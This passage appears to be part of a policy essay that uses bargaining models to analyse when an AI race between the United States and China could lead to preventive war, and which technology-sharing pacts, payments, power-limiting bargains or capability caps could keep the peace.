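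The case for the RAND finding is also weaker for covert attacks. If sabotage costs the laggard only a hundredth of the total, a delay of seven periods is enough to justify it, compared with 29 when the cost is a tenth. Mueller warns that defences deter little if an attack costs almost nothing, because a state can try even when it will probably fail. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI industry in return will not always work either, because a state that is losing the race might give up its weaker programme to destroy a stronger one.

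### When the leader has nothing to fear

A leader has a preventive motive to attack only if it expects to lose its monopoly. If its lead compounds so quickly that nobody can catch up, it can keep 0.9 or more without fighting, whereas war would bring it 0.8. It therefore waits, and RAND's ordering no longer holds.

If an AI lead compounds rapidly, only the laggard has a preventive motive, and it has to act before AGI arrives. In the original model, a side that could take less than a fifth of the stakes by force never fights, however much further it expects to fall. A laggard that waited until it could take only a tenth would therefore have waited too long to attack. This moves the danger from the years after AGI to the period before it.

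This is compatible with the finding that attacks are most likely when governments expect the first state's advantage to last, provided the leader believes that its monopoly will last only if it attacks. If the leader expected to keep its monopoly anyway, it should have less reason to attack, though a laggard would have more. Suppose the leader's closest rival is a few weeks behind, and a few more months of automated research would put the leader out of reach. An attack that briefly delayed the rival would then turn a temporary monopoly into a permanent one. In the example, such an attack would be worth 0.8 to the leader, and the best available peace would be worth 0.55.

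That motive depends on whether AGI increases military power before the rival catches up. Mueller assumes that large economies and armed forces will take more than a few years after AGI arrives to adopt it widely. If a rival needs only months to copy it, the leader will lose its monopoly before its share reaches 0.9. The leader will have a better model than its rival but little additional power to defend.

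In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones close together, leaving too little time for any of them to reshape the international order. They add that a state with a temporary lead would be unsure how large the lead was or how long it would last, so it would have less reason to do anything dramatic. Their view is plausible if the gap stays at several months and research continues at its present speed. If AI makes research much faster, a lead of several months could be enough to reshape that order.

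Delaney argues that the gap in capabilities is what counts, so a monopoly may also have no clear beginning. A government might argue for months about whether it had a monopoly worth defending. The United States knew in 1945 that it alone had the atomic bomb, and it still did not launch an attack to keep its monopoly.

A leader with nothing to fear could still attack because becoming much stronger has given it new opportunities for aggression, or because AI has made war cheaper. These are two of the six paths to war in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a 2025 article by Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues that RAND summarises. Neither requires the attacker to be in decline. But a laggard that knew it was weak would normally give way before a war, so both explanations still need a reason why the two sides could not reach a deal.

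### When both sides expect to decline

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides agree about which of them is rising. Such agreement is unlikely because measurements of the American lead conflict. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also note that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles.

In the original small model, suppose each side has a share of 0.5 today. The table shows what happens when they hold different expectations about their own future shares. As before, a side attacks if p − δp′ is above 0.11.

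| What the two sides expect | p − δp′ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each expects to stay at 0.5 | 0.05 for each | Both keep the peace |
| One expects to fall to 0.3, the other to rise to 0.7 | 0.23 and −0.13 | The declining side attacks |
| Each expects to fall to 0.3 | 0.23 for each | Both prefer to attack |
| Each expects to rise to 0.7 | −0.13 for each | Both prefer to wait |

When both sides expect to fall, each would reject a deal that gave it all the benefits of the present period, and neither would offer the other such a deal.

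A small disagreement can be enough to cause an attack. Each side attacks if it expects its share to fall from 0.50 to 0.43 or lower. If the two sides share the gains from peace equally, each attacks only if it expects its share to fall below a third.

Two governments that each expected to fall behind the other would benefit from comparing what they know, since they cannot both be right. But a government that says it is falling behind may be trying to lull its rival, and proving it would mean revealing its weaknesses. Clandestine attacks add to the problem because, as Rendall and colleagues note, one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems.

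If both sides expect to rise, each is willing to make concessions today because it expects to recover them later. Each expects to claim 0.8 of the benefits after the shift. Those shares add up to 1.6 times what exists, so at least one side will be disappointed. Their optimism only postpones the dispute, and they may later fight because both still think they can win.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University believes the long period of ambiguity before AGI is the main danger. In her chapter of a collection she wrote with colleagues, she argues that a faster and more transparent race could make states safer by giving them a shared understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competing companies and states cut corners on safety and security.

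The small model supports Kreps only in part. Better information would prevent a war caused by both sides wrongly expecting to decline. But it could also reveal that one side really was about to fall from 0.5 to 0.3. That side would then have good reason to attack, and better information would not solve this commitment problem.

### What governments seem to believe

In Mueller's account, a race could lead to war only if it gives a government a reason to use force and the government then decides that using force is worth the risk. At both stages, governments act on what they believe about AI, right or wrong.

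American statements mostly describe a race that the United States is winning. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues also quote President Trump, who said in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and added that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and would stay there.

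A government that believed this would see its lead as lasting, so it would have no preventive reason to attack. The statement may have the opposite effect in Beijing, where officials hear that the winner will take everything and that the American president expects to win. Public boasts are weak evidence of what a government privately believes, but a rival cannot be sure they are only boasts.

Mueller therefore advises a leading country with an anxious rival not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He doubts that the American government could succeed at this, because AI companies get much more attention than it does and attract investment by promising dramatic results.

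Keeping the government at a distance from those companies may not reassure China either. Patell and Guest cite Xiao's finding that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power after the company's AlphaGo system reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. Chinese officials could therefore see a private American breakthrough as a shift in power between the two states, even if Washington did not control it.

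There is less evidence that China expects a sudden defeat. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and the warning from its minister of state security was about threats to infrastructure.

Mueller writes that China might be content to let the United States develop AGI first, expecting to copy it and put it to better use. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. They would then concentrate on espionage, and attacking the projects they hoped to copy would be counterproductive. But if American security improved or research accelerated, they could quickly come to see their position as Japan saw its own in 1941.

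The public evidence better fits two governments that expect to do reasonably well than two that expect to decline. Such expectations make an early attack less likely, but either government could suddenly change its mind, and a single secret briefing about its rival's progress could matter more than years of public statements.

### Preventive war between nuclear powers

In the title of their 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues refer to the dangers of being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI. They take the danger of war seriously, but give several reasons to doubt that a war would begin as a preventive one.

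One reason states might not attack is that officials have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This reason is weakening, since METR's findings at Anthropic give governments evidence that AI is already accelerating AI research. An attack might also fail, since it is unclear whether hacking could stop a determined AI programme. Bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state doing that to stop research that looks harmless.

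They allow for an exception if a state can see that its rival's AI is going through an intelligence explosion. The state might then risk nuclear war rather than let its rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States accepted such a risk during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. That example is closer to an attempt to keep an advantage than to a laggard's attack, because the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, and Soviet missiles in Cuba would have narrowed the gap. American officials also had photographs of the missile sites, whereas an intelligence explosion would happen inside computers that foreign governments could not easily inspect.

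War could also begin over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Fear about the future balance of power could make each side less willing to back down, even if neither would have attacked over AI alone.

The RAND researchers share much of this scepticism. In the article on six routes to war, Burdette, Mueller and their colleagues cite nuclear deterrence, institutions that help manage crises, and political leaders' tendency to avoid escalation. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the low end of the range of opinion on preventive conflict and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end.

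Mueller is less confident about small attacks. A state can be fairly sure it will be blamed for an air raid, but may hope to conceal a cyberattack or an assassination. The victim could respond more forcefully than expected, and the dispute could grow into a war that neither side would have started deliberately. The low probability of a planned war therefore depends partly on how governments handle these incidents.

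States can also reduce the damage they expect from losing the race. Clark reports that the RAND study recommends spreading AI development across well-protected data centres, so that an attacker cannot stop it by destroying a few sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would add ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. They present their strategy as a way to avoid disaster however AGI develops, without having to win the race or slow it down.

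Protected data centres make an attack less effective, which deters a laggard from attacking to prevent a monopoly and a leader from attacking to keep one. Defences against AI-enabled weapons reduce how much power a state loses when its rival pulls ahead. In the example, if these defences raised what the laggard expected to keep from 0.1 to 0.2, it could get 0.28 from the best available peace, compared with 0.2 from war, so it would have no reason to attack.

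## Which bargains a leader and a laggard can keep

A state can build defences without its rival's consent. An agreement with the rival could achieve more, but nobody would enforce it, so it lasts only if each side always does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Whether that is possible depends on how large the lead is and whether it is growing or shrinking.

### A pact to share technology

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a race in which a leader and a laggard build up AI knowledge one unit at a time. At some point a discovery turns out to be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that decides the race. Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries that will take. Each period has four steps:

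1. Each state decides whether to do research.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery, which adds one unit to its knowledge. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. If a discovery is the breakthrough, the race ends.
4. Otherwise, the state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to give the other.

Every unit of knowledge yields the same benefit each period. The two states split the benefit of what both know, and the leader keeps all the benefit of what only it knows. Research costs 1 per period. After the breakthrough, each period the winner gains a fixed amount and the loser loses a fixed amount. Knowledge from the leader brings no risk of accidents, because the leader has already tested it.

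Under the pact, the laggard gives up research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough. If either side cheats, both return to racing permanently.

The leader can be certain it will reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets a growing stock of useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. But the laggard accepts that it will lose the race, and the pact doesn't limit what the leader does afterwards.

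### Why the gap has to be the right size

When ordinary advances in AI are worth little, a race is easiest to avoid if one side is far ahead, because a laggard with no hope of winning stops doing research even without a deal. But if ordinary advances are valuable enough, the laggard will carry on however far behind it is. Stafford and Trager find that when the prize for winning is also large, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large, which they call the Goldilocks effect.

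In one of their examples, a unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period. A state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough. Each state's research causes accidents that cost both sides an average of 0.25 per period. The winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4, and δ is 0.95. Solving the model with these numbers shows how much each side gains by keeping the pact instead of starting a race.

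| Gap in units | Leader's gain from the pact | Laggard's gain from the pact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | −4.1 | The laggard races |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | Both keep the pact |
| 3 | −0.5 | 5.8 | The leader stops sharing |
| Very large | −2.3 | 10.3 | The leader stops sharing |

At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. At a gap of three, it would accept the pact, but the leader would rather keep its latest discovery to itself because the laggard is unlikely to catch up.

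Higher stakes can make a deal easier. If defeat brings a loss of only 1 per period instead of 4, the leader won't share at any gap, because it doesn't fear defeat enough. If the loss is 8, the pact works at a gap of three but not at two. The leader then worries about rivals that are further behind, and the laggard has to be further behind before it will give up its chance of winning.

A pact therefore becomes harder to reach over time, whether the lead shrinks or grows. If the lead is shrinking, the leader increasingly wants a deal but the laggard becomes less willing, so the leader has to offer to share while the laggard still expects to lose. If it is growing, the laggard increasingly wants a deal but has to get one early, before the leader loses interest. A pact that starts in time also stops the gap from changing, which prevents the shift in power that makes other promises fail.

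Stafford and Trager suggest that, under a pact, the leader could hand over everything it had developed up to a certain date. That would hold the time lead constant, but not the capability ratio. In the growth equation, the share of power held by a laggard that stayed exactly six months behind still fell from 0.40 to 0.14 in the last year before an explosion. If the lead compounds, a pact would have to shorten the delay as research sped up, just when the leader had the most to gain from refusing.

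The model also assumes that the laggard can resume research immediately. A real laggard that had disbanded its research teams would need time to rebuild them, and a leader whose AI did most of its research could use that time to build a lead too large to close. Keeping its researchers working on something close to the forbidden technology would make the laggard safer, but it would also give the leader more reason to suspect cheating.

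### When accidents keep the leader honest

Fear of the laggard's accidents can make even a distant leader keep its promise to share technology. In the example, the leader keeps sharing however far ahead it is if a racing laggard's accidents would reduce its payoff by more than 0.45 per period, instead of by 0.25. A distant leader no longer fears losing the race, but it would rather give technology away than have the laggard experiment.

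This depends on how much risk a distant laggard would take. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study a race in which each state can deploy a technology early, before it knows how to use it safely. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very far behind, the laggard does not deploy early, and the shared danger is lower than it would be if the laggard caught up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes the risk of deploying early because it has no other way to win, and the danger falls if it catches up.

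A leader therefore has the most reason to fear a hostile rival that is behind but still in contention. Helping that rival catch up could make a disaster less likely, but it would also give away the lead. Sharing only safety knowledge does not always solve this problem. Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology somewhat safer can increase the total risk, because states then deploy more powerful versions of it.

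### Why payments fail where sharing works

In a simpler deal, the leader would pay the laggard not to race. A single large payment does not work, because the laggard can take the money and continue its research.

Regular payments can also fail because the laggard learns nothing while it is paid not to race, so every discovery the leader makes widens the gap. Suppose the laggard would drop out without being paid once it was ten units behind, so the leader would stop paying at ten. At nine, the laggard can see that one more discovery will end the payments, so it does better to start racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at nine, which gives the laggard a reason to race at eight. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so the deal never begins.

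This is the same commitment problem as in the small model. Payments compensate the laggard for losing power but do not prevent the loss, so the leader eventually has no reason to keep paying. Under the sharing pact, by contrast, the laggard's threat to resume the race is as credible after ten discoveries as after one.

Stafford and Trager also find cases in which payments work and sharing does not. If discoveries are rare enough, the laggard can expect payments to last so long that their eventual end hardly matters. Payments are least reliable when discoveries come quickly, and a leader with a compounding lead would expect quick discoveries.

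### Cheating, and the nuclear precedent

Either side could cheat in secret. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research that the leader cannot see. It cannot openly use what it discovers, and an accident would reveal the research. The pact still holds in some cases, such as when the breakthrough is probably far off or an accident would do great damage. The laggard then does better to take the free technology than to do secret research for a small chance of winning.

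In another extension, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, much as outsiders cannot see a company's unreleased models. The leader therefore hands over one unit on a fixed schedule, whether or not it has discovered anything. This also works in some cases, but it can break down by accident. If a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share, the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is cheating.

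The paper's title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Other countries, several of which could have built a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between those that had the bomb and those that did not. The superpowers revised the draft to promise access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. About forty countries can now build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

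It is hard to say how much of this is due to the bargain. Many countries also had the protection of a nuclear ally. The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States had not committed to helping countries that gave up the bomb. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

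AI would be a harder case. Inspectors can usually distinguish a power station from a bomb factory, but the same AI model can help design medicines and build its own successor. The treaty also mostly restrained countries that were not competing with the superpowers for first place, whereas an AI pact would have to restrain China.

### Why a dominant leader is hard to believe

A laggard that gives up the race still has to worry about how the winner will behave. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. The promise is modest, since the United States could still drive hard bargains over trade or influence. They find that such a promise is hard to make believable, for two reasons.

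They call the first the *power shift problem*. How the United States behaves today may be weak evidence of how it would behave with far more power. Penalties that look serious now may also no longer deter it. A government normally keeps its word partly because other countries can punish it later, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer need their cooperation. If AI made it very rich, even a huge fine might be trivial.

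The *type shift problem* is that a government's intentions can change. Voters may choose a more aggressive president, or the same officials may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. No government has held that much power before, so rivals have no record to judge it by.

A leader cannot prove its good intentions by making a large sacrifice in advance, because an aggressive leader would accept any sacrifice that a restrained one would. Suppose a leader of either type would lose 10 in a preventive war. If it avoided the war, an aggressive leader would gain 50 by exploiting its dominance, while a restrained leader would gain nothing more. A restrained leader would therefore give up as much as 10 to avoid the war, and an aggressive one as much as 60.

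A penalty larger than 50 that applies only if the leader breaks its promise will make even an aggressive leader hold back, so its rival does not need to know which kind of leader it faces. Patell and Guest discuss several attempts to create this kind of penalty, such as placing American assets in escrow with a third party. It is difficult to make the penalty large enough and to keep the assets out of reach of a country that could defeat whoever held them.

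Their appendix also sets a limit on how much a laggard can doubt the leader's future intentions and still keep the peace. If the laggard would lose 10 from a preventive war and 40 from a dominant leader's aggression, it keeps the peace only if it thinks the leader is at most 25 per cent likely to turn aggressive.

That limit assumes the leader is certain to become dominant. Patell and Guest consider this unrealistic and argue that doubt about the leader's dominance makes the laggard much easier to reassure. If the laggard thinks the leader has only an even chance of becoming dominant, it can tolerate a 50 per cent chance that a dominant leader would be aggressive. If it thinks the chance of dominance is below 25 per cent, it needs no reassurance.

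The same reasoning suggests why promises are harder to believe when a lead compounds than when it erodes. A leader whose lead compounds may outgrow every penalty it has agreed to. When a lead erodes, the laggard has to promise moderation, but the former leader can still punish it after it catches up, by cutting off trade, forming alliances against it or going back on its own concessions. These threats may not be enough to secure generous terms, as the small model shows, but they remain after the balance changes.

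### Bargaining over the shift itself

A third kind of agreement limits the change in power instead of trying to control how a state uses its power later. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objects that models like Powell's allow states to divide territory but not to negotiate over the weapons and resources that decide who would win a war. If the declining side fears the rising side's future advantage, the rising side could give up part of it now.

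In Chadefaux's model, two states bargain over both the disputed good and the resources that give them power. If those resources have no other use, war never happens, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise be, because the rising side hands over enough of its strength that it has to show restraint later.

In the small model, a leader that gives up part of its rise can avoid an attack and still become considerably stronger. A laggard that expects to fall from 0.3 to 0.1 attacks, which leaves the leader with 0.6. If the leader slows its rise so that the laggard keeps just over 0.21, the laggard accepts peace and the leader gets about 0.8 rather than 0.6.

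A shrinking lead requires a tighter limit. A leader at 0.7 attacks unless it expects to keep about 0.66, so the laggard could rise only from 0.3 to 0.34. The laggard would still get about 0.4, compared with 0.2 from war. But its government would have to give up nearly all hope of catching up, which may be hard to defend at home.

States have made bargains of this kind. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept France's navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a British attack. After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, but the United States had a larger economy and was building a fleet that would soon overtake Britain's. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Britain was the declining leader and the United States the rising laggard, so the treaty shows that a rising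 state will sometimes restrain itself, though it does not show that Britain would otherwise have attacked.

Chadefaux describes several reasons why such bargains can fail, and most of them apply to AI:

- Military strength may also be a source of wealth. A state can scrap a battleship without becoming much poorer, but limiting AI could mean giving up medicines and economic growth. War can then return if the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side does.
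- A state that weakens itself to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against others. American companies that slowed down for China's sake might fall behind developers elsewhere.
- Domestic opponents may reject the deal. In 1930 an assassin attacked Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he signed a further naval agreement that many in the army and on the right saw as treason.
- Some kinds of strength are hard to hand over or divide. A company can delete a model, but its researchers cannot forget how they built it.

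The last problem makes it easier to limit future AI than to reverse progress that has already happened.

### A cap on AI capability

On 30 November 2026 two of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed something close to this. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits would rise over time. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI companies would agree on the limits and would have to put safeguards in place before each increase.

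The suggested measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that each company commit not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures, published Anthropic's own figures and said that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he wrote that perplexity, though an excellent research tool, has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity does not depend on *reinforcement learning*, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. So a cap on perplexity could encourage companies to put more effort into that stage.

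Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence on how much progress a cap would miss. It compared open-weight models with the same first-stage performance and found that their scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If the most advanced models behave the same way, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that they may not. With a cap in force, companies would have much more reason to look for improvements elsewhere.

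If a lead were compounding, a cap that halved both sides' growth rates would help only for a while. The laggard whose share of power was about to fall from 0.40 to 0.14 within a year would drop only to about 0.33 in the first year, which is a small enough loss for it to keep the peace. In the second year its share would fall to 0.14, and the deal would break. The extra year would be valuable if the two governments used it to agree on something stronger. A cap that halted growth completely could stop the gap from widening, but it would also have to cover reinforcement learning and the use of AI in research.

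### Who gains from a cap

When a lead compounds, the cap clearly benefits the laggard by preventing or delaying its decline. The leader gives up a chance of dominance, but it should still accept the cap if it believes that it could otherwise lose control of its own AI or that the laggard would otherwise attack. A leader that fears neither does better without a cap, so its promise to observe one is not believable.

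The effect on a shrinking lead depends on the type of limit. A common ceiling stops the leader first and lets the laggard keep improving until it reaches the same level. Suppose the leader is nine points ahead on Epoch AI's index, about the gap between the best American and Chinese models in late 2025, and the laggard is improving by 14 points a year. If the ceiling slows the leader to about half that rate, the laggard catches up in roughly 16 months. The leader will have given up the faster progress that might have saved its lead.

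A declining leader would gain more from a fixed ratio, like the one Choiseul observed, which limits the laggard to some fraction of the leader's strength. The laggard has little reason to accept a ratio if it expects to catch up, unless it fears an attack. A laggard that expects to fall further behind might welcome a ratio, because even permanent second place would be better than losing more ground.

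A common ceiling can also change which side has to trust the other. Before it takes effect, a laggard facing a compounding lead cannot rely on the leader's promises. Once the leader has stopped at the ceiling and the laggard is catching up, the leader becomes the declining side and has to trust the laggard to stop there too. The danger is greatest if the laggard can use a secret project to reach the ceiling and pass it before the leader can restart.

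Rising limits create a further difficulty because somebody has to decide whether companies have met the safety standard for each increase. A leader that controlled the safety tests could raise the limit whenever it was ready to move on. The Baruch Plan had a similar problem, since the Soviet Union could expect to lose any vote on whether a stage was complete. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which is too harsh if companies really have to meet a standard before each increase.

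Outsiders would also need to check the figures. Publishing perplexity gives competitors a clearer picture of where a company stands, as Pachocki admits in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Kaplan's decision to publish Anthropic's figures in return shows that rivals can sometimes exchange such information. Anthropic also plans to bring in independent evaluators, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, who could help verify a slowdown.

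These arrangements involve American companies, and neither government has to follow them. If only American companies observe a cap, Chinese companies can use the time to catch up, and that restraint makes the United States the declining side. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust a limit that American companies had set for themselves, because those companies would choose the evaluators and the US government could tell the companies to ignore the limit.
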